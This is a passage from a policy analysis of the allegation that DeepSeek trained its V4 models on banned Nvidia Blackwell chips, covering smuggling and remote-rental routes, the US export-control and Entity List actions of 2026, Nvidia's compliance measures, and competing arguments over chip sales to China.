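Epoch AI's total and the trade figures from Nanos and colleagues both exclude chips that Chinese companies use remotely in foreign data centres. The number of such chips is also large, and in 2025 Chinese companies could often rent them legally.

The best public evidence comes from a New York Times investigation of September 2026, which Asia Times summarises. Reporters went through thousands of shipping records, contracts and company documents on Aivres, a California server maker partly owned by the Chinese company Inspur. Inspur has been on the US Entity List since 2023, but Aivres is not on it. Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia, including more than $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips. The newspaper found that Chinese customers, including Alibaba and TikTok's owner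 ByteDance, ultimately used the servers.

The Chinese dealers' prices for B200 servers were about 50% above normal, which implies a normal price of roughly $300,000. At that price, $3 billion would buy 10,000 servers containing a total of 80,000 Blackwells. Racks cost more per GPU, so the actual number of chips may be lower, but it is still many times what DeepSeek needed.

Megaspeed may have served similar customers. Its internal records cover 110 contracts and $13.3 billion in transactions and show links to Alibaba and Inspur, according to *Megaspeed’s $13 billion Nvidia deals expose links to Alibaba and Inspur* (The News International, 2026), a summary of a Reuters report.

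Some of the chips are in the United States, or were at first. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified two Nvidia customers with Chinese owners. Some such companies had leased or resold the chips to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Nanos and colleagues add that a Chinese company can legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

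A chip can also move from one group to the other. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that some Blackwell servers built by Aivres had gone to Southeast Asia and then into China. A record of chips being shipped to Malaysia therefore doesn't prove that they were still there when a Chinese company used them.

Renting would have been much cheaper for a single training run. V4-Pro's pretraining would take 3.08 million GPU-hours on GB200s, which would cost about $12 million at an assumed $4 per GPU-hour. Buying the same number of Blackwells, 2,140, from Chinese dealers at 2025 prices would cost $110 million to $130 million. But DeepSeek had plenty of other work for the chips, which makes owning them more attractive. A foreign provider could also end the rental if the US changed its rules, and some Chinese companies would rather not keep their models and data on someone else's machines.

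### Which route fits the evidence about DeepSeek

The evidence about DeepSeek points to different routes:

| Evidence | Blackwells in China | Blackwells abroad |
|---|---|---|
| US official: a data centre in Inner Mongolia | fits | does not fit |
| The Information: smugglers dismantled servers and took them to China | fits | does not fit |
| V4-Flash weights: B200 or B300 | fits | fits |
| V4-Pro weights: GB200 or GB300 | possible | fits more easily |
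| Estimated number of chips | fits | fits |

Both accounts from unnamed sources put the chips in China, and both fit what dealers there were selling in 2025.

V4-Pro is harder to explain this way, because the chips that match it come mainly in racks. Some racks did reach China, and Nanos and colleagues mention a video of GB200 smugglers on the Chinese social network RedNote. But DeepSeek would have needed about 30 racks for V4-Pro, which would probably have been easier to find in Malaysia or Thailand than in China. If DeepSeek trained V4-Flash in China and V4-Pro abroad, the official could have been right about a cluster in Inner Mongolia but missed that DeepSeek trained its largest model elsewhere.

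Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought enough Blackwells into China in 2025 for more than 40 clusters of 3,000 chips. A trade of that size removes the objection that DeepSeek could not have found enough Blackwells, but it does not show that DeepSeek bought any. The Justice Department's announcements of the Super Micro and Texas cases do not mention DeepSeek.

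## What Washington and Nvidia did after the allegation

By early December 2026, more than nine months after the official spoke to Reuters, there was no public sign that the US government had charged DeepSeek, fined it or put it on the Entity List. Washington and Nvidia did tighten their chip controls, but mostly in November, during a scandal at Nvidia involving a different company, Megaspeed.

| Date (2026) | Step | Connection with the DeepSeek allegation |
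|---|---|---|
| 24 February | a House subcommittee chairman promotes the Chip Security Act | cited for it |
| by 14 May | H200 licences for about ten Chinese companies | came after it, under a policy set before it |
| 31 May | guidance on foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies | came after it, no known link |
| mid-June | press reports that DeepSeek's Entity Listing is on hold | a US panel had approved the listing before it |
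| early November | Nvidia limits its cloud customers' Chinese revenue | came after it, no known link |
| 16 November | licence rule on remote access | came after it, at most an indirect link |
| 23 November | Entity Listing of Megaspeed | came after it, from an older investigation |
| 30 November | Nvidia makes location checks mandatory | came after it, no known link |

### H200 licences for Chinese companies

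Opponents of chip sales had cited the allegation against letting China buy H200s, but the administration approved the sales anyway. By 14 May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. If all ten bought their full allowance, they would have 750,000 chips, with more combined computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025.

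The licences followed from the case-by-case policy BIS had adopted in January, so the allegation did not cause them. DeepSeek is not among the four buyers named above.

None of the chips had arrived by mid-May, because Beijing had told Chinese technology companies to wait. Lenovo confirmed it had approval to sell H200s in China under Nvidia's licence, but deals had stalled, according to Daily Sabah's *US reportedly clears sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to 10 Chinese firms*. Jensen Huang joined Trump's trip to Beijing that week to try to break the deadlock.

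On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads BIS, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) adds that the "very small quantity" Kessler described included chips sent to Hong Kong. By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters story. That is enough to pretrain a model like V4-Pro in about a month.

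In November, The Information reported in *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* that Kessler, the head of the agency that enforces the export controls, had pressed staff in recent months to approve H200 sales faster, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. If they were right, he was trying to speed up legal chip sales to China in the same year that an official accused DeepSeek of using banned ones.

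### The guidance on foreign subsidiaries

BIS's 31 May guidance concerned Blackwells, but probably had little to do with DeepSeek. It confirmed that sellers needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary in another country. The official had said DeepSeek's chips were in China, where nobody doubted that a licence was necessary. BIS said it was answering recent questions from exporters, and named no company.

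BIS also allowed "bona fide operators" of existing data centres to go on using, storing and servicing their chips "until further notice" if they otherwise complied with the regulations. Hogan Lovells took this to cover data centres that had received chips without a valid licence, and thought it suggested that continuing to use the chips would not violate General Prohibition Ten, which bans dealing in goods that one knows were exported illegally. A Chinese company that had bought Blackwells through a subsidiary in Malaysia might therefore have been able to keep using them.

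The reprieve was uncertain, however. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that BIS did not define "bona fide operators". The term might exclude a subsidiary that had hidden its Chinese parent from the seller. BIS also pointed exporters to its procedure for reporting their own violations. *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as a possible sign of stricter enforcement. The guidance thus put more pressure on past sellers than on the data centres that had the chips.

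### DeepSeek and the Entity List

In mid-June Reuters reported that a US interagency committee had approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, but that the administration had not listed them. The committee made that decision in 2025, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), so the February allegation cannot have caused it. The allegation could have given the administration a reason to complete the listing, but evidently did not.

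The case for listing DeepSeek went beyond chips. Stan recalls that a senior State Department official told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations. Such support matches one of the grounds on which BIS had said it could list foreign AI developers, and a listing on that ground does not require proof that DeepSeek had any Blackwell chips.

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the administration wanted to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. A Chinese summary of the Reuters story, *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企* (齐, 2026), gives more detail. The committee includes officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and Treasury departments. One source said Kessler had been trying since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies. BIS did not answer directly, saying it used many tools, including the Entity List, every day. But Philip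 Luck of CSIS pointed out that the US had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade.

The freeze covered many companies that had nothing to do with Blackwells, so the fact that DeepSeek wasn't listed is weak evidence that officials doubted the allegation. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian, asked about the report, repeated that China opposes the use of the Entity List against Chinese companies, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026).

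Listing DeepSeek would have had limited effect on its supply of advanced chips. Sellers already needed a licence to send it Blackwells because it is a Chinese company, and a listing would not have stopped it from renting them abroad. A listing would have extended the licence requirement to ordinary servers, software and technical help from US companies, and made foreign suppliers more cautious.

The US government did accuse DeepSeek by name in the September advisory on distillation, but the advisory imposed no penalty.

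### The remote access rule

On 16 November, BIS filed its largest change to the chip controls since the allegation, and it took effect on 19 November. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) introduced two licence requirements, which some news reports treated as one.

One licence requirement applies to data centres in any foreign country. A seller needs a licence if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS decides applications case by case. Recommender systems, which choose the posts or products that users of an app see, are exempt. The exemption may help ByteDance, but it would not help a developer of language models such as DeepSeek.

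The other licence requirement applies to advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptable. Buyers with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the seller reports the shipment. This part of the rule is mainly meant to prevent smuggling. A shell company in Malaysia like those in The Information's December 2025 report would need a licence before receiving any servers.

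Smugglers could move to countries other than the five on the list. C4ADS had found diverted shipments passing through India, for example. The rule lets the commerce secretary add countries, and BIS threatened governments that tolerate evasion with consequences such as import restrictions.

According to Morrison Foerster, the limit for "significant" is a combined TPP of 12 million, either at one data centre or across several linked ones. Data centres are linked if their operators network them to share work and data as a single whole.

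BIS measures the performance of single chips in TPP, so the limit can be converted into a maximum number of Blackwells. The table below compares that number with the estimates for training V4, again assuming 35% utilization.

| | V4-Flash | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | B200 | GB200 |
| TPP per chip | 36,000 | 40,000 |
| Chips allowed without a licence | 333 | 300 |
| Chips needed for a 60-day run | 610 | 2,140 |
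| Length of the run on the allowed number | 110 days | 428 days |

If the rule had been in force in 2025, training V4-Pro in a foreign data centre without a licence would have been impractical. DeepSeek could still have trained V4-Flash that way in under four months. In practice the allowance may be smaller, because the rule appears to count all of a data centre's Chinese customers together. DeepSeek could also rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites, which would not suit one large training run but would work for experiments or serving users.

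If a data centre buys its chips for other customers and later starts to provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, whoever makes the change also needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". The rule applies to exports and transfers abroad, so it does not appear to cover data centres inside the United States, where Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips.

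Morrison Foerster also warns that the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access. This could matter if DeepSeek used rented Blackwells for V4. But a data centre operator accused of breaking the law in 2025 could point out that BIS itself calls the licence requirement a "new control".

The rule's opening summary and background do not mention DeepSeek. They warn that Chinese companies could use rented chips to train models with military and intelligence uses. The allegation may have added to a general worry about Chinese access to Blackwells, but it does not explain this rule well, because the official thought the chips were in China. The White House's claim that Moonshot had used GB300s in Thailand explains it much better.

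Unemployment Labs published its forensic study only four days before BIS filed the rule, which left very little time to write such a detailed regulation. The Nvidia scandal is a more likely reason for the timing. *US moves to block China’s remote access to AI chips* (2026) presents the rule as one of the scandal's consequences.

In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said that officials at the National Security Council and the Treasury had ordered the rule and written it themselves. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Agencies do not normally disown their own regulations, and BIS's wording suggests that other parts of the government pushed the rule through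 against some resistance at Commerce.

### The Megaspeed listing

On 23 November BIS filed a notice adding seven entities in Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia to the Entity List. They include Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed. BIS cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and there is no public evidence that it supplied DeepSeek.

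The Megaspeed investigation began long before the DeepSeek allegation. Late in 2024, a Commerce Department official visited one of Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and became suspicious after seeing AI chips packed in boxes (Wright, 2026, *The Trump Administration’s Megaspeed Blacklisting Comes With a Glaring Loophole*). In May 2025, Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company the following month (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*, 2026). BIS then took another 17 months to list Megaspeed.

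Earlier in November, Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting to a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspected of spying for China, an allegation Beijing called groundless. The scandal made it difficult for Commerce to keep delaying a decision on listing Megaspeed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blamed the department for not having listed the company, and Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill to force a decision within 30 days. Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying he had been careful not to upset China. Trump also assured Nvidia's board that Huang's return would not threaten national security, and the board reinstated him a few hours before BIS posted the listing.

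Chris McGuire, who had wanted tougher action, doubted the listing would work. Many earlier listings of this kind carry a footnote that extends the ban to foreign-made goods based on US technology, but the Megaspeed listing does not. Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan, so Wright concludes that nothing would stop Megaspeed from buying them through a supplier there. McGuire thought Commerce had either made a drafting error or weakened the listing on purpose.

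BIS rejected this reading. A spokesperson said it was now unlawful to export any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed, wherever the chip was made. A Commerce official said existing regulations already covered AI chips shipped abroad, so the listing did not need the extra provision.

BIS seems to have the better argument on Nvidia's AI chips. Morrison Foerster notes that the remote access rule kept the worldwide scope of an existing provision on foreign-made advanced chips. The new licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand also applies whether or not the buyer is on the Entity List. So even if McGuire is right about the listing, a Taiwanese supplier would need a licence to send Blackwells to Megaspeed in Singapore. The missing footnote could still matter for foreign-made goods outside the chip controls, such as ordinary servers.

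The listing's direct effect may be small, because Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed. It showed that BIS was willing to list companies over suspected chip diversion without waiting for a conviction. But all seven entities were in Southeast Asia, so the administration could list them without adding any of the mainland companies on its stalled list.

### Nvidia's own measures

Nvidia had begun to restrict its foreign customers a little earlier. It told cloud providers outside the United States that they must earn at least 51% of their revenue from customers outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). The report came out on 7 November, a few days before Huang resigned, so his departure did not prompt the requirement.

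Nvidia's limit is looser than the government's for a large data centre. A provider that rented out 10,000 Blackwells at a uniform price could let Chinese customers use 4,900 of them. Unemployment Labs' best estimates for the two V4 models add up to 3,000 to 4,000 chips, so one such provider could have supplied all the chips DeepSeek needed. But Nvidia's limit could be stricter for a small provider that depends on Chinese customers. A provider with 300 B200s would be under the government's TPP limit but could rent only about half of them to Chinese companies.

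On 30 November Nvidia announced that non-US cloud providers would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets an operator verify the identity and location of its GPUs for BIS audits. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* notes that the tool had been largely optional until then. Nvidia also created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. Its board had set up an export control committee earlier that month.

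Mandatory location checks could expose the kind of deception alleged in the Super Micro case, where inspectors counted non-working copies of servers, because a dummy cannot run Nvidia's software even if it carries a real serial number. Servers that a smuggler had dismantled and shipped to China would also stop reporting from their registered address. The checks would help only if Nvidia or BIS investigated quickly when chips disappeared, and they would do nothing about Blackwells already in China. They also would not reveal remote use by a Chinese company, since the chips would be where the operator said they were.

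The requirement applies to companies that rent out computing power. It might not cover a buyer that claimed the servers were for its own use, as the company in the Super Micro case allegedly did.

Nvidia appears to have been responding to the Megaspeed affair and the new rule. TechPowerUp reports that the software will help apply the rule worldwide. Huang's written testimony to the Senate three days later also dealt with Megaspeed, not DeepSeek.

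### Bills in Congress

The clearest use of the allegation was in Congress, where Huizenga cited it within a day to support the Chip Security Act. It gave the bill's supporters a prominent example, though it was not the origin of the bill.

Nine months later, the Nvidia scandal gave the Chip Security Act a much stronger push. By 24 November it was on course to become part of the year-end defence legislation, together with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis*. The three bills would restrict China's access to AI chips and the equipment for making them. They had support from both parties and from leading AI developers, including OpenAI, and Congress could have passed them within weeks.

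## What each side says the case shows about chip sales to China

The dispute over selling AI chips to China began before the DeepSeek allegation, and most of the arguments don't depend on the allegation being true. The main exception is Chris McGuire's, which depends on DeepSeek having broken the export rules, not just used Blackwells. The table shows how each argument would be affected if DeepSeek had rented its Blackwells abroad, which US rules generally allowed at the time.

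| Argument | Policy it supports | If DeepSeek rented its chips legally |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire: companies that break export rules will not keep conditions on military use | sell China no AI chips | loses its main example |
| Khan: smuggling shows that China is short of chips | refuse H200 licences | the shortage remains, with other evidence for it |
| Sacks and Huang: sales keep China on US technology | sell China some chips | unaffected |
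| Controls do not work, because the chips arrived anyway | relax or end the controls | the case shows a gap in the rules, not failed enforcement |
| Beijing: the controls politicise trade | lift the controls | unaffected |

### Conditions against military use

McGuire told Reuters that exporting any AI chips to China was dangerous. He said China's leading AI companies were "brazenly violating" US export controls, so nobody could expect them to obey a condition against using US chips to support the Chinese military.

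DeepSeek is an example of this only if it obtained Blackwells illegally and knew it. The traces in V4's weights cannot establish that. McGuire also spoke of "companies", while the official had accused only DeepSeek of using banned chips.

Other cases can partly replace this one as evidence. In October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University, which has ties to China's military and is on a US blacklist, bought two H200s from a Chinese supplier, according to a procurement record described in *Nvidia's Grip on AI After Huang* (Barber 2026). The record does not show how the chips entered China. If they came from a licensed shipment, somebody broke the license conditions, much as McGuire predicted. If smugglers brought them in, the purchase is weak evidence of how licensed buyers behave. It is also poor evidence of military use, because the chips were for the university's management school.

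Jensen Huang's Senate testimony gives McGuire's argument more support. Huang said the smuggled computers came from "our customers' customers' customer", according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). If Nvidia loses track of its chips after a few resales, it would struggle to enforce conditions on H200s inside China. The January rule relies heavily on the Chinese buyer to screen its own customers, and the independent laboratory tests the chips only before they leave the United States.

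The best reply to McGuire is that a licence gives a Chinese company something to lose. The company has no legal way to own a Blackwell, so it gives up little by buying a smuggled one. But a company with a licence for 75,000 H200s could lose later shipments if BIS caught it helping the military, so how it behaves under a ban is an imperfect guide to how it would behave under a licence. That threat works only if BIS has a fair chance of finding out, and outsiders can see very little of what a Chinese data centre computes.

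McGuire's conclusion also goes further than his evidence supports. Proof against DeepSeek would be a good reason to refuse DeepSeek a licence, but a weaker reason to refuse ByteDance one. It would justify refusing every Chinese company only if those companies would pass chips on to each other, or if the Chinese military would benefit even when they obeyed every licence condition.

According to documents that John Moolenaar's House committee obtained, the Chinese military later used models that DeepSeek had developed with Nvidia's help. This is some evidence for the worry about military use, and it does not depend on smuggled Blackwells. In his opening statement, Senator Tim Scott demanded an end to advanced chips going to China, citing smuggling and remote access in general rather than DeepSeek (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

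### The shortage of Chinese chips

Saif Khan, by contrast, took the smuggling of Blackwells as a sign that China makes far too few AI chips of its own. He told Reuters that approving H200 sales would therefore be a "lifeline" for Chinese AI companies.

DeepSeek is a weak example of the shortage. The H800s it was thought to own could have trained V4 in a reasonable time, so a preference for Blackwells would show that they are better chips, not that DeepSeek needed them. But plenty of other evidence supports Khan's claim about the shortage.

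McGuire compared Huawei's likely output with Nvidia's after the H200 decision of December 2025. The best US chips were then about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and he expected the ratio to reach 17 by late 2027. He tested two assumptions about the number of chips Huawei would make:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, middle case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
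| Huawei chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
| High case as a share of Nvidia's total computing power | about 5% | about 4% | about 2% |

McGuire considered the high case extreme because it was double the highest public estimates for 2025. Epoch AI has since put Huawei's 2025 output at the same 800,000, although its count may include more of the weaker models. McGuire's conclusion still holds at that number, because Huawei would have produced only a twentieth as much computing power as Nvidia.

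Nvidia supplies the whole world, however, so China could produce far less than Nvidia and still meet its own demand. Comparing China's production with that demand is more useful. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer for the United States?* (2026) estimated that the January rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, mostly H200s, with about four times the computing power of all the AI chips China could make in 2026. That implies Chinese production equal to roughly 250,000 H200s.

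McGuire's middle case is much higher. A million Huawei chips, each with 80% of an H200's power on paper, would equal up to 800,000 H200s. The two think tank estimates differ by a factor of about three, though both authors favour strict limits on sales. Even the higher estimate is far below demand, since IFP says Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January. Buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need, but supply would still fall short even if real demand were much lower than the orders suggest.

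According to a report from late 2026, SMIC, the leading Chinese chipmaker, was running at 98% of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over*).

It is harder for Khan to explain why China did not take the lifeline. Kok and colleagues cite a 5 November Reuters report that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. McGuire had explained China's earlier refusal of the H20 as a tactic to get better chips, or possibly a failure to understand its own shortage. But the US approved a better chip, and eleven months later Beijing was still withholding approval. It seems more likely that Beijing chose to accept a shortage for now to guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers.

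Chinese companies and the Chinese government therefore seem to want different things. H200s would help the companies, as Khan says, but US approval alone does not get the chips to them.

### Whether legal sales would replace smuggling

Prices suggest that letting Chinese companies buy H200s legally would not stop them from buying smuggled Blackwells. IFP gives the reported price of an H200 for China as $27,000, or about $1,700 per 1,000 points of TPP, the BIS measure of processing power. In mid-2025 dealers in China were charging $52,500 to $61,250 per B200, or about $1,460 to $1,700 per 1,000 points, apparently with the server included. For the same computing power, smuggled B200s were therefore no more expensive than H200s, and a developer needed fewer of them.

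Legal H200s could still replace smuggled ones for companies that can get a licence, but blacklisted universities cannot get one. Northwestern Polytechnical, which is blacklisted, paid about $123,000 for two H200s, more than twice the reported price of licensed chips.

Smuggling has so far added to the legal supply. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of the AI computing power in China at the end of 2025. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, an independent Chinese advisory firm, told Kok and colleagues that foreign data centres provide another 30% or so of the computing power Chinese firms can use. A very rough combination of the two estimates would put smuggled chips at a little under a quarter of the total, and legal imports and Chinese chips together at a little under half. DeepSeek may have had a choice of several of these sources, which is one reason its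 use of Blackwells does not show how it got them.

### Selling chips to hold back Huawei

David Sacks and Jensen Huang argued that sales of advanced US chips discourage Huawei and other Chinese competitors from working harder to catch up. In a statement to House lawmakers on 1 December, Huang wrote that a ban on all sales would push China to build up its own industry and that the US could not "cede AI infrastructure leadership to China", according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

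The argument is that Chinese developers will buy Nvidia's chips if they can and will then keep writing software for them, so Chinese chipmakers will lose the customers they need in order to improve.

DeepSeek's behaviour fits the first two steps fairly well. Its training code was written at least partly for Nvidia's chips, and it reportedly went back to them after failing to train a model on Huawei's. China's market has also changed as Huang would expect. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) describes Chinese chips as rarely taken seriously before the 2022 controls, when Nvidia had 95% of the market. Wang puts Nvidia's share in 2025 at 55%.

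The decline does not prove that the controls caused China's progress. ChatGPT came out the month after the controls began and increased demand for every kind of AI chip. Beijing was already trying to make China self-sufficient in chips before the controls. Hugging Face calls the controls a "catalyst" for Chinese chipmaking, but its evidence is mainly that Chinese chip production sped up as the controls tightened.

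The evidence from 2026 counts most against the last step. McGuire answers that Huawei lacks manufacturing capacity, because US and allied controls keep SMIC from buying the best equipment. If SMIC's factories are nearly full and customers are waiting more than a year, an extra H200 does not take a sale away from Huawei today. H200 sales could affect decisions about new factories, which depend on the sales expected years ahead. But Beijing can protect those expected sales by keeping Nvidia out, as it has been doing.

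The DeepSeek case gives little reason to think that Chinese developers lose interest in Huawei's chips when they have access to Nvidia's. If the allegation is true, DeepSeek had several thousand Blackwells and still gave Huawei several weeks' head start on V4. DeepSeek had reasons to want both, since it needed far more chips to serve its users than to train models.

Sales to China could also leave US customers with fewer chips. IFP found only weak public evidence that selling the H200s already in stock would do this. But new H200s need the same scarce type of memory as B200s, and IFP estimates that every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 B200s. Based on the two chips' TPP figures, the delayed B200s would have 1.7 times the processing power of the H200s that China gained. This conflicts with a principle in Huang's Senate statement, that America should have the most advanced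 chips first and more of them than any other country.

Huang has an obvious financial interest, having valued the Chinese AI market at $50 billion. CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) reports that he was once sure that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China and that China was not using American chips to train its weapons. He did not express that certainty to House lawmakers in December. The case for low-risk sales depends on these assurances, although the point about Huawei's incentives does not.

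### Whether the controls work

If DeepSeek got several thousand Blackwells despite the ban, that may suggest the ban failed. Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, makes a broader version of this argument in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*. He thinks Washington cannot control computing power without extending the rules to more and more of the digital economy. He also argues that the US is creating the rival it fears by driving Chinese companies to local suppliers.

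The rules have expanded as he describes, from shipments of certain chips to China in 2022 to rented computing power in 2026. This expansion is a drawback, but it does not show that the controls have no effect.

Judging the effect of the controls requires comparing China's chip supply with what it would have been without them. The US has about three quarters of the world's AI computing power, according to IFP. Chinese buyers paid dealers well above the normal price for B200s, and DeepSeek blamed regulatory constraints for a cluster it could not fill. The controls evidently made chips scarcer and more expensive, though they did not stop a determined buyer from getting a few thousand.

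The controls have done less to hold back China's models. By DeepSeek's own estimate, V4-Pro's reasoning was only months behind that of the best closed models. Hugging Face argues that scarcity probably encouraged DeepSeek and others to find and publish ways of training and running models with less computing. That would be unwelcome in Washington, but methods that save computing also help companies with many chips, and US developers can read the same papers. The controls may therefore have reduced China's computing power substantially but the quality of its models only a little.

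Large-scale smuggling is now documented well enough that critics of the controls can make this point without the DeepSeek case. But the remedy still depends on how DeepSeek got access to its Blackwell chips. If smugglers brought them into China, Washington needs better inspections and tracking. If DeepSeek rented them in Malaysia, there was no violation to find, and only a change in the rules could have stopped it.

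### The first effects of the November restrictions

The restrictions on remote access are an early test of these arguments. On 18 November, two days after BIS filed the rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule could make a future version of the company's Hunyuan model take longer to develop. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the next day that the company might scale back its long-term plans for data centres, Kok and colleagues report. Bankers also stopped work on a proposed $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance.

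Suppliers also reacted. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that Dell and Super Micro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Some data centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips. Nvidia also had reason to be cautious because of its scandal, so the rule probably doesn't explain all of this.

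Before the rule, IFP had projected that Chinese firms' remote access to computing power would grow from about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later, according to Kok and colleagues. That increase is more than twice the output that McGuire's middle case implies for Huawei in 2026. The rule's effect on this growth will depend on how many licences BIS grants.

Small laboratories may suffer most. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to cope best because they invested early in data centres in China. Moonshot and MiniMax might have to rent computing capacity from these rivals. DeepSeek has its own hardware but is among the buyers waiting for new Chinese chips.

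Huawei gains customers from the restrictions but cannot quickly make more chips for them while SMIC's factories are almost full. Experts cited in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expect the tighter rules to reduce Chinese laboratories' access to chips in the short term and to give Beijing another incentive to develop its own. McGuire and Huang could therefore both be right, over different periods. Much depends on how fast SMIC can expand, which in turn depends on the separate controls on chipmaking equipment. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called those controls crucial in June, and they would limit Huawei whether or not Nvidia sold chips to China.

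These reports date from the rule's first few weeks and are mostly warnings and forecasts. The rule has yet to take full effect, because data centres already serving Chinese companies have until February 2027 to get a licence. No one has yet identified a Chinese model that was delayed or performed worse because of the rule.

### Beijing's objection

China's embassy responded to the allegation by accusing Washington of overstretching the concept of national security and politicising trade. Beijing had made a similar argument after the October 2022 controls, when it filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization calling them discriminatory trade barriers, according to Hugging Face.

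The objection depends on the premise that the US is using security as a pretext for protecting its commercial lead. There is some evidence for this, since Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell H20s in return for 15% of the revenue and H200s in return for 25%, and a fee does not reduce a military risk. China Money Network notes that the controls also help leading US laboratories keep their advantage. Mueller goes further, saying that some of those laboratories want protection from competition.

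A policy can serve commercial interests and still address a real danger. The US kept the ban on Blackwells while allowing sales of weaker chips, which is consistent with a view that more powerful chips pose a greater risk. Beijing is also in a weak position to complain about politicised trade, because Chinese regulators reportedly told companies to cancel orders from Nvidia, and China too has cited national security, including for its limits on rare earth exports.

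Beijing objects to the US export rules themselves, so proof that DeepSeek had smuggled Blackwells would not answer its objection. Chinese law allows companies to import the chips through customs, so DeepSeek could have filled a data centre in Inner Mongolia with Blackwells without breaking any law that Beijing recognises.
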